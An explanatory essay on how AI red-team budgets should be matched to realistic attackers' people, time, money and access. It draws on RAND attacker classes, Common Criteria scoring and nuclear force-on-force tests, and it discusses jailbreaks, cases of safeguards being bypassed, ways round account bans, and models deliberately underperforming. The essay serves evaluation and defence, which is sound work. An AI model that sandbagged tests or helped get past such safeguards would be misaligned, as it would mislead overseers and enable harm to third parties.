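# Matching AI Red-Team Effort to the Resources of Realistic Attackers

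## Why a red team's budget decides what its result means

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an outside evaluator to learn what a real attacker could do to it. The people or programs that carry out the attack are the red team. The practice developed in computer security, where a bank might pay specialists to break into its network before a thief does, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised descendant. Before a developer releases an AI model, a red team tries to get dangerous help from it, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer, and sometimes a government, relies on the result when deciding whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

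A red team stands in for the attackers people worry about, such as terrorists, criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services. These attackers have their own people, time, money and access. The result of six contractors spending three weeks trying to misuse a chatbot may or may not apply to any of them, depending on how the two sides' resources compare.

### Two tests under one name

People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the broad range of practices now called that, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many writers treat "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" as the same thing. The distinction is worth keeping because the two require different resources.

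In a capability test, evaluators try to find out what an attacker could get the model to do if nothing stood in the way. They often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. If a helpful-only model fails to write working attack software, it probably lacks the ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure: list the ways the model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks that measure the relevant skills, try to get the model to do them, and hold the model back if it succeeds.

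Elicitation is the step where evaluators try to get the model to do the tasks, and it can take a good deal of effort. A model that fails a programming exercise on a single attempt may pass once evaluators let it run its code and read the error messages. They can also improve the prompts, add other tools, or train the model further on similar tasks. If evaluators skip all this and a determined user does it, the user gets more out of the model than the evaluation did. This difference is called the elicitation gap. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a way to estimate what moderate extra effort would achieve without doing all the work up front. Evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures, and judge which ones a little more effort would easily fix.

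A red team's result also depends on test-time compute, the computation a model spends while working on a task. It is usually counted in tokens, the chunks of text the model reads and writes. A model might solve 20% of a set of hacking exercises with a million tokens per exercise and 40% with ten million. A plot of success rate against tokens is a capability curve. If evaluators stop while the curve is still rising, their result reflects their budget as much as the model's ability.

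A safeguard test examines the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help: training to refuse, filters that block harmful questions and answers, and bans on suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is a technique that gets the model to help anyway, such as rewording a refused question so that the model answers it. Some jailbreaks work on only one question, but a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as most of a list of questions about chemical weapons. Each study sets its own threshold for "most".

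The result of a safeguard test is best read as a measure of the effort an attacker needs. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give each red-teamer a set of harmful requests and plot the number fulfilled against hours spent. Other studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests on which an attack works within a stated budget, such as three requests in a hundred with ten tries at each. Others estimate a cost to break, the money, compute or labour an attacker must spend to find a working jailbreak. Security engineers have an older term for the same idea, the work factor, as when a safe resists a skilled burglar for thirty minutes. The effort needed can vary a great deal within a single model, depending on the type of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK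 AISI), a government body, said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

The two tests call for different spending. Most of the budget for a capability test goes to compute, tools and engineers who know how to train models. A safeguard test needs people who are good at tricking models, and enough hours for them to run out of ideas. Which test matters more depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model. An attacker running a copy on a rented server doesn't face the developer's filters or account bans, and can try to train the refusals away. The safety argument for such a model therefore has to rest mainly on the capability test.

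### The red team as a substitute

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety research group, sets out the logic that both tests share. Its name for the exercise is "human-bounding elicitation": putting an upper limit on how far a human adversary could push a model towards dangerous performance, whether by prompting it, by building tools around it or by training it. The method is a substitution. The developer takes out the unknown attacker and puts in a "bounding adversary", a red team that is at least as dangerous. If the red team can't reach the dangerous result, the attacker presumably can't either. (The post deals separately with the possibility that the model itself underperforms on purpose, which is a problem of a different kind.)

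A red team's failure is informative about real attackers only if the team is "at least as dangerous" as they are. Redwood Research's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone wolves, and each is probably more skilled. If so, it is reasonable to conclude that the terrorists couldn't do what the contractors failed to do in a fair trial. This comparison is a judgement about labour and skill, made without a count of terrorists. It is easy to accept here, but would be much harder to accept if the attacker were a foreign intelligence service.

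A red team needs more than the right headcount and skill to stand in for real attackers. Clymer and colleagues work out the other requirements for an attacker they define as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team must want to succeed. Staff who own shares in the developer have a reason to fail, since a clean result helps the launch, so they propose hiring contractors without equity, paying them a bonus for raising the measured risk, and dropping those who do much worse than their peers. The team must also have whatever the attacker will have, including a cash budget, other AI models, access to black markets, and any description of the safeguards that the developer plans to publish. However, the team can't break the law, while a real attacker might get round an identity check illegally, so the developer has to ask experts how much to allow for that.

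The red team should have some advantages over the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may need models without safety training, and permission to train them further, while the public gets only monitored access. Extra access is one way to make up for limited time, since a team with a few weeks cannot repeat everything that attackers will try over a year.

A red-team budget is matched if it gives the team at least as much attacking power as the attacker being modelled. The 100 contractors are a matched budget if that attacker is a lone terrorist. Because a budget can only be matched to a particular attacker, UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to name the threat actors when they state what their safeguards must prevent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies the same principle to elicitation,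 suggesting that prompt-based jailbreaks may be enough for a test that models a basic attacker, while a test that models an expert could include further training of the model and purpose-built tools. The best-known scale of attackers, from the research organisation RAND, has five classes of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

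No budget lets a red team match the whole field of ML research, which keeps improving methods of prompting and training models. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". A red team that was strong enough in March may be too weak in September, because by then anyone can download a technique that nobody had in March. The post proposes forecasting such improvements and repeating the test as methods advance. The red team reads the same published research as the terrorists do, so it keeps its lead over them, though not over the field as a whole.

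This works only if the red team continues after the model's release. Clymer and colleagues point out that a far larger pool of people then starts looking for jailbreaks. Most of them mean no harm, but a novice attacker can use what they post. The hypothetical developer in the paper therefore keeps its red team searching the internet for jailbreaks, and buying any that are for sale, for as long as the model is available. A developer also needs a way to respond to what the red team finds. It can patch the safeguards or restrict access if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, so the red team for an open-weight model has to represent future attackers as well as present ones.

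### What it means to find nothing

Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators usually assume, without saying so, that if they could not make a model do something dangerous, the model probably can't do it and is therefore safe to release. The strength of that inference depends on how hard the evaluators tried.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how good. Start with the odds that a model is dangerous rather than acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of the test draws out harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After n independent trials with no harm, multiply the odds by

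[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

When a test result multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by a number near 1, evaluators have learned almost nothing from it. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful output on one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable model on one in two thousand. If a model gives no harmful output on a fixed list of 520 prompts, the odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by 0.77. An evaluator who started at 50% would now put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 44%. If both rates were ten times higher, the same result would cut the odds about fourteenfold, so a clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones.

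Kaur adds that these rates depend on the procedure as well as the model, and so on who is attacking and with what. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a jailbreak within a lone attacker's reach, and ignore false alarms. If a hurried team with a 5% chance of finding such a jailbreak, if it exists, reports that it found none, the probability that there is one falls to 49%. If a strong team with a 90% chance of finding it makes the same report, the probability falls to 9%.

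Nobody knows these chances in practice, and Kaur's figures for red-team campaigns are illustrative. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which they aren't when a team repeats its favourite tricks. The practical course is to report the budget next to the result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, does this. Its testers ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They reported that an attacker using their tools would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, but added that this "is not a certificate of safety".

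A floor of this kind holds for only one method of attack. In more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming, people found only one fully successful attack on a set of Anthropic's filters. UK AISI later got through the same filters with a fully automated attack. The earlier result was valid for human labour, but attackers can use other resources.

### Too weak and too strong

An attacker can surely break safeguards that a weaker red team has broken, and will probably fail where a stronger team has failed. But if a weaker team fails or a stronger team succeeds, the result doesn't show whether the attacker would succeed.

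When a weak red team finds nothing, the result gives false comfort. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this Chinese open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% of requests after a trivial attack. An evaluator who had only asked directly would have called the model very safe. A weak test can also find some weaknesses but understate them. FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models jailbreaking expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns of the same false sense of security in tests of AI companies' own defences, where organisations often give red teams too few resources or forbid the attacks that would work, and where no general standard yet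 exists for testing against OC5.

A red team can also be too strong, though this error gets less attention. A team far stronger than any likely attacker will break nearly everything. In Kaur's terms, its chance of success is then about the same against an acceptable model as against a dangerous one, and when q₁ equals q₀ the result does not change the odds. Clymer and colleagues want tests to lean towards caution, but still warn that overly conservative ones risk "crying wolf" and burdening developers for no gain. Skilled testers are also scarce, so weeks spent on an attack that no plausible adversary would mount leave less time for testing one that needs few resources and that thousands of people could carry out.

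A break can also be real but give an attacker nothing new. Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* relays a similar complaint, that jailbreak researchers often ignore whether a web search would turn up the same material.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig also records. It restored the model on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass had led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities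 and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In a statement after the launch, Anthropic said that governments, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards in the weeks before release, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

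This account comes from a company with an obvious interest in making the bypass look small, and the company itself made the comparison with weaker models. The episode also doesn't show that Amazon's researchers were too strong a team. But if the comparison is right, all users of a widely used model lost access to it for nearly three weeks because of a narrow finding that gave attackers nothing they lacked. The finding also had a lasting effect, because the new filter that blocks the technique flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

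## Describing attackers by people, time, money and access

To match a red team to an attacker, someone first has to quantify the attacker's resources. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to compare a defence's work factor, the effort needed to get around it, with the resources of a likely attacker. They took this principle from analysts of physical security. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That may be enough if the attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through the whole list in less than half a second.

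Saltzer and Schroeder added that many defences don't allow this sort of calculation. An attacker might need an hour or ten years to find a programming mistake that lets them in, and the time is very hard to estimate. Jailbreaking a language model is mostly a matter of searching for mistakes, so researchers have to measure its work factor by experiment.

### Five classes of attacking operation

RAND (2024) defined its classes of operational capacity for a report on protecting the weights of advanced AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full. Each class describes an operation rather than an organisation, and gives a rough upper limit for it. A leading cyber power, for example, can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only its handful of top priorities reach OC5.

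| Class | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones |
| OC2 | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets |
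| OC3 | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access, or an insider with access and far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 | Experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
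| OC5 | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art in those fields | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budget column covers only what the attacker spends on a single operation. An OC4 operation, for example, has 100 people for a year and at most $10 million. That is at most $100,000 per person-year, which would pay for salaries and little else. The budget excludes the hacking tools and intercepted communications, which the state has usually paid for already.

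RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and six people from the security industry. The researchers consulted experts to set the classes as thresholds along a continuum. Real attackers vary in funding, skill, headcount, infrastructure and access, but the researchers deliberately combined these into one scale so that they could pair each class with a security level. A company at level 3, for example, could expect to stop OC3 operations. This pairing is simplest if the classes nest, so RAND defined each class to include all the capacities of those below it. A company protected against spies could then expect to be protected against hobbyists too.

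The experts also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each class. They agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, probably partly because of secrecy. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Opinions also varied widely on methods outside ordinary hacking, such as bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers. A red team that imitates OC2 is therefore copying an attacker the field knows fairly well, while one that claims to imitate OC5 has to guess at abilities the experts dispute.

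### Scoring an attack by points

The Common Criteria are an international standard under which laboratories certify security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Their method starts from the attack and works back to the attacker it would take. Evaluators who follow Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the official handbook, give points for five things that an attack requires:

- elapsed time, from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months;
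- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several distinct fields;
- knowledge of the product, from 0 for public information to 11 for secrets that only a few individuals hold;
- window of opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access;
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of purpose-built ones.

The total is the attack potential an attacker would need. Up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High. A product that claims to resist High attackers fails if an attack worth 24 points or fewer breaks it. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators needn't test weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, but they record them as residual vulnerabilities. AI red teams could use the same rule to decide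 which attacks not to test, as long as they list them.

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot with filters and account bans, and an attacker wants a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical weapons. The scoring goes like this:

1. The attacker needs six weeks to find a jailbreak that works, which falls in the band up to two months (7 points).
2. Devising a new attack takes an expert (6).
3. Everything that the attacker has to know about the chatbot is public (0).
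4. The developer bans accounts that trip the filters, so the attacker has to work through a string of them for more than a month. The handbook counts access for a month or longer as difficult (10).
5. The attacker writes extensive scripts to generate and try out variants, which count as specialised equipment (4).

The total is 27, or Beyond High, so this attack wouldn't stop the chatbot from passing at the most demanding level.

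Suppose the attacker does the six weeks of work at home on an open-weight model, finds a jailbreak that also works on the chatbot, and uses the chatbot only on the last day. Access becomes easy and the total drops to 18. The attacker then posts the jailbreak on a forum, where a layman can copy it in an afternoon with one account.

| Factor | Found through live accounts | Found offline, then used | Copied from a forum |
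|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **18** | **1** |
| Rating | Beyond High | Moderate | Basic |

The chatbot and its safeguards are the same in all three columns. The handbook allows in principle for an attack to be easier to reuse than to find, since it notes that freely distributed attack tools can remove the need for expertise. But copying an attack on a smart card may still require laboratory equipment, while copying a jailbreak requires only a keyboard. An evaluator should therefore score a jailbreak twice, once for finding it and once for reusing it.

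The bands are also too coarse for chatbots. UK AISI's five-hour jailbreak and its ten-minute ones would both get 0 points for time, because the lowest band covers anything up to a day. Common Criteria acknowledges that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. Even the scoring in its worked example is debatable. An attacker guesses a PIN at an unguarded terminal in about 42 hours, and the handbook gives the attack a total of 1 point. But its table gives 1 point for the time and, taken literally, another for "easy" access. The extra point makes no difference in this example, but it could in others, because the Enhanced-Basic band is only four points wide.

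The method improves on a ranked list of attacker classes by letting one resource substitute for another. A team with better equipment may need less time, and evaluators following the handbook use the less demanding combination. An AI developer who copied the method would have to record which combination the red team tried.

### The attacker that a nuclear plant must repel

Nuclear regulators specify an attacker in advance and require plants to be able to defeat it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this attacker the design basis threat. NRC's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines it as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system has to withstand. The federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry automatic weapons and explosives,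 know which equipment to hit, and have help from inside. They may also use vehicle bombs on land or water, and a plant must be ready for a cyber attack too.

The regulation doesn't give the number of attackers. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it was well known in the 1990s that the number was three, plus one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault. The commission assumed a stronger threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and now keeps the details from the public.

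The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) does explain how the agency arrived at the new number. Staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They compared the result with known attacks on protected sites and terrorists' own training manuals, and consulted law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Some members of the public wanted plants to defend against 19 attackers, the number who took part on September 11. The commission replied that one official US report treated that day as four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The largest case in the data could therefore be counted as either one group of 19 or four groups of about five.

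The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the design basis threat at what a private guard force "should reasonably have to defend against", not at the worst case. It left active defence against air attack to the military and other federal bodies, because that would take weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, that private guards can't have. The design basis threat therefore describes an attacker and also sets which attacks the guards are responsible for stopping. An AI developer that tests its safeguards only against criminals and lone terrorists is limiting its responsibility in a similar way, and should say who is supposed to deal with other attackers.

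Inspectors then stage mock assaults on each plant, which is about as close as any industry comes to a matched red team. NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes a simulated raid every three years in which a mock adversary force tries to destroy key equipment and the plant's guards try to stop it. The force trains to common standards for fitness, tactics and firearms, and active-duty advisers from US Special Operations Command evaluate its performance. Before 2001, plant operators often assembled the attackers from their own guards, guards from other plants and state police, which made the tests inconsistent.

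Those earlier tests were still informative, even though the official threat was small at the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* reports that by 1998 the mock attackers had achieved their objective at 27 of the 57 plants tested, although the owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. The Union is an advocacy group that opposes the commission's policy, but on its figures a modest attacker was enough to expose a problem at nearly half the plants.

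The NRC is now reversing part of the reform. On April 3, 2026 it approved a new inspection programme that it says takes about half the resources of the old one. By 2028 it will stop leading the mock assaults, and plant operators will run them while its staff observe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The operators being tested will again be in charge of the attackers, as an AI developer is when its own shareholding employees do the red teaming.

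### Imitating known groups

Banks describe attackers by their usual methods. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018), a bank hires one firm to gather intelligence and another to attack. The first firm works out which real groups are likely to target the bank and how they operate, then turns this into a few scenarios. The second firm carries out the scenarios on the bank's live systems, and only a small team inside the bank knows it is a test. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme is similar.

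The attack phase of a TIBER-EU test lasts about three months, while a real group can take as long as it likes. TIBER-EU partly makes up for this with "leg-ups". If the testers get stuck, the bank's control team can give them information or a foothold that a patient attacker would eventually have gained. The testers continue from there, and the report records the help. A three-month test can therefore cover the later stages of an attack that might take a year, though it can't show how likely the attacker was to get that far.

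AI red teams have borrowed little of this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, in which the AI papers didn't report a pre-engagement stage for planning the exercise. It also finds that AI red teams don't imitate adversaries properly. They can fix part of this by copying the procedure. Intelligence about attackers will be harder to get. A bank can draw on years of reports about the gangs that rob banks, but no comparable record exists of terrorists trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot.

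### One scale for unlike attackers

Skill, money and access don't rise together in real attackers as they do in the table of classes. A machine-learning student with $500 has an OC1 budget but may be better at jailbreaking than ten experienced network intruders. A wealthy terrorist group may have an OC3 budget and no one who can program. RAND sensibly advises readers to pick the class that fits best and adjust for the differences, but if a safety report states only "tested against OC3", readers can't tell whether the testers made any adjustments.

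Motivation doesn't appear on the scale. The design basis threat fixes it at the maximum, since its attackers are willing to die for their goal. The Common Criteria discuss it at length but leave it out of the points, on the grounds that a motivated attacker will acquire the expertise and resources. RAND included it in the feasibility scores, for which experts had to consider whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and risks. A chatbot developer who used RAND's scores would therefore also be using estimates of a thief's reluctance to get caught, which might differ greatly from that of someone typing questions into an anonymous account.

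OC3 is the most awkward class because it combines criminal syndicates with insiders. A syndicate has ten professionals and up to $1 million but no inside access, while a disgruntled researcher has staff access and hardly any budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the original explanation for grouping them, that defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. That is a good reason for a security chief planning a budget, but a poor guide for a red team, which has to play one attacker or the other. Ten hired hackers with $1 million will show what a syndicate could do to a chatbot's filters, but not what would happen if an employee switched the filters off. The developer would need to test that separately, with one person, a normal staff account and almost no money.

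The feasibility scores make the problem worse because each one reflects whichever member of the class is best at that method of attack. Together, the OC3 scores describe an attacker with an insider's access and a syndicate's tools, and few real attackers have both.

### From stolen weights to a public service

RAND defined its attacker classes for theft, and its report explicitly excludes misuse of legitimate public interfaces. Several things change when a developer applies the classes to misuse.

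A thief has to break in, and much of the difference between the higher and lower OC classes lies in their means of doing so, such as attack infrastructure, human intelligence and physical operations. Someone who wants to misuse a public chatbot only has to open an account, so most of those resources are of little use, at least until the developer starts checking identities. The skills also differ, as the definitions of OC1 to OC3 refer to expertise in information security, while a would-be poisoner needs to be good at jailbreaking and know enough chemistry to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

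The number of attackers also matters more for jailbreaks than for theft. The feasibility scores give the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when many attackers try. For theft by states, this raises the chance only modestly, since few states are capable of it. But a popular chatbot has many millions of users. If each amateur has a one in a thousand chance of finding a jailbreak, and a thousand try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With five thousand, it is over 99%. The true figures would be lower because people try the same tricks, so their attempts aren't independent. However, one successful amateur can publish the jailbreak for the other 4,999 to use. A developer who tests against one OC1 attacker is therefore testing against a much weaker threat than the many OC1 attackers the model will actually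 face.

Weight theft and jailbreaks also differ in what counts as success. A thief who copies the weights has succeeded, and the owner knows what it has lost. A jailbreak is only one step towards harm, since the user still has to act on the answer, and the victims are usually strangers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* notes that cyber red teams concentrate on harm to the organisation that owns the system, whereas people can misuse an AI model to attack others. A bank that underestimates its attackers mostly loses its own money, but when an AI developer does so, much of the harm falls on other people, so the developer has less reason to test against a strong attacker.

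The five classes could still be used for misuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have already adapted them once, from attacks on model weights to attacks on the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They kept the classes unchanged but asked experts to rate the attacks again, and added six methods that matter because people can pass on a technique in conversation. The new ratings differed in substance, with experts judging that even OC1 attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and careless settings, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Adapting the classes to misuse would similarly require listing the ways to get harmful help from a public model and judging afresh which classes could manage each one.

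## Turning an attacker's resources into a test budget

A red team that stands in for ten criminals needs at least as good a chance of success as the criminals would have. Testers usually have advantages that let them reach this with fewer than ten people. To plan such a test, a developer has to convert each of the attacker's resources into something it can give the testers, then decide how much less the testers need because of their advantages.

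### Labour, skill and compute

Labour is the simplest resource to convert, since it is the number of people multiplied by the hours each works. But this treats every hour as equal, and someone who has jailbroken twenty models gets more done in an hour than a beginner does. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each tester, so a developer can see how much the testers differ and consider which one the attacker most resembles.

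According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, attackers vary both in their technical ability to get more out of a model and in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. If an attack requires a chemist's knowledge, extra hours of jailbreaking can't make up for lacking it. Technical skill can also be worth a lot of money. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

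The model also adds to the attacker's skill. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An attacker whose model reliably completes the apprentice tasks has apprentice-level help, so a developer who ranks attackers only by what they can do unaided will underestimate them.

A developer can convert an attacker's money into compute by working out how many tokens it would buy. At $10 per million tokens, $10,000 buys a billion. An evaluator who spreads the same $10,000 evenly over 100 hacking exercises can use only ten million tokens on each, while the attacker can use the whole billion, a hundred times as much, on the one company they want to rob. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that UK AISI wants people to read every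 estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the compute budget behind it, and concedes that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

### Attempts, accounts and calendar time

Hours are a poor measure of an automated attack, because a script can send a thousand versions of a request while a person is writing one. The limit is the number of attempts the script can make before the attacker runs out of accounts. If the developer bans an account after 20 flagged requests, and the attacker can get 50 accounts, the testers need at least 1,000 flagged attempts.

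Bans also slow down people who work by hand. If the developer enforced them during a test, the testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts, and the results would vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the delay from bans separately. In the main evaluation, the developer bans nobody but tells testers when it would have done so and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team works out the size of the penalty by looking for ways around the identity checks.

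If the second team needs six hours to get a new account, and a tester would have lost ten accounts in 40 hours of work, the developer records 100 hours. Each hour of the tester's labour then stands for 2.5 hours of an attacker's. This figure depends heavily on how far the second team was limited to legal methods, and so on the experts' adjustment for illegal ones. A criminal who buys stolen accounts might need only one hour for each, in which case the developer should record 50 hours and the factor falls to 1.25.

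Extra testers can't make up for a shortage of calendar time. Twenty-four people working for one week put in the same 960 hours as four people working for six weeks, but they see only a week's worth of newly published jailbreaks and repairs. The hypothetical developer in the paper retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has found. A real attacker has laboratory work to do between questions and could use only about three answers a day, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could get the whole list of requests answered before the next update. To keep the comparison fair, the developer updates the safeguards during the test after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

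### What access is worth

Testers can do more per hour than an attacker mainly because the developer cooperates with them. The largest advantage is access to a helpful-only model, or one with its filters off, which spares them the work of jailbreaking. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the institute notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

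*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success of this kind as a lower bound on what the model can do. The success is weaker evidence about any particular attacker, because someone using the public version would first have to get past the safeguards. An estimate of how long that takes has to come from a separate safeguard test.

In a safeguard test, the testers' advantages over a real attacker are smaller but add up. The developer can explain to the testers how its filters work. Testers may fulfil requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas an attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. In the set-up that Clymer and colleagues prefer, testers can also submit an answer for grading and learn immediately how good it is. A real attacker with a subtly wrong answer might lose weeks in the laboratory before noticing.

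Other differences favour the attacker, who can break the law and use techniques that appear after the test ends. Testers also have a deadline, while an attacker who fails after six weeks can wait for a new version of the model and try again. A developer that counts only the testers' advantages will overestimate how much attacker effort each hour of testing represents.

### Four testers against ten attackers

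Suppose a developer wants to know whether its safeguards would hold against ten criminals working full-time for three months, roughly an OC3 operation. The criminals would put in about 5,000 hours. The developer hires four testers for six weeks, who work 960 hours in total. To match the criminals' effort, the testers would have to achieve in one hour what the criminals would achieve in about 5.2.

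That factor needs evidence, and the ban evaluation can provide some of it. If bans account for a factor of 2.5, the testers' skill and their knowledge of the defences have to account for the remaining 2.1. The developer could check this by recruiting eight similar people, explaining the filters to four of them, and comparing how many hours of work each group needs to find a jailbreak. The comparison should leave out ban penalties, because the 2.5 already covers them. With only four people in each group, one lucky guess could change the result a great deal, so this would be only a rough check. If the criminals can buy stolen accounts, the ban factor drops to 1.25, and skill and knowledge of the defences have to account for 4.2.

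The factor greatly affects what a clean result means. Suppose that each hour of the criminals' work has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak, and that 5,000 hours give them a 63% chance of finding at least one.

| Attacker hours that one tester hour is worth | Testers' chance of finding a jailbreak in 960 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 5.2 | 63% |

Testers who are only twice as productive as the criminals would miss the jailbreak about two times in three, even though the criminals would probably find it. This estimate crudely assumes that the chance of finding the jailbreak is the same every hour, when people actually try their best ideas first, but it shows why a developer shouldn't just assert that its testers are "more expert".

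A developer that can't justify the full factor can add testing hours instead. If it trusts only the factor of 2.5 from the ban evaluation, it needs about 2,000 hours, or eight people instead of four for six weeks. Adding hours quickly becomes impractical against larger attackers. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, puts in around 200,000 hours, so four testers with six weeks would need advantages worth a factor of about 200, which would be hard to support with any experiment.

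### One strong attacker or many weak ones

Matching the budget to the strongest plausible attacker can miss a greater risk from many weaker ones. If 50 independent attackers each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A single skilled group with a 40% chance is far more likely to succeed than any one of them, but less likely than the fifty combined.

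The two threats also call for different tests. Fifty loners working 100 hours each spend 5,000 hours in total, the same as the ten criminals. But the criminals share their notes and build on each other's progress, while each loner starts from nothing and probably tries the same well-known tricks first. To imitate the loners directly, a developer would need many fresh testers who work briefly and never speak to each other. Ten would be too few, because if each has a 2% chance of success, the probability of seeing even one success is only 18%.

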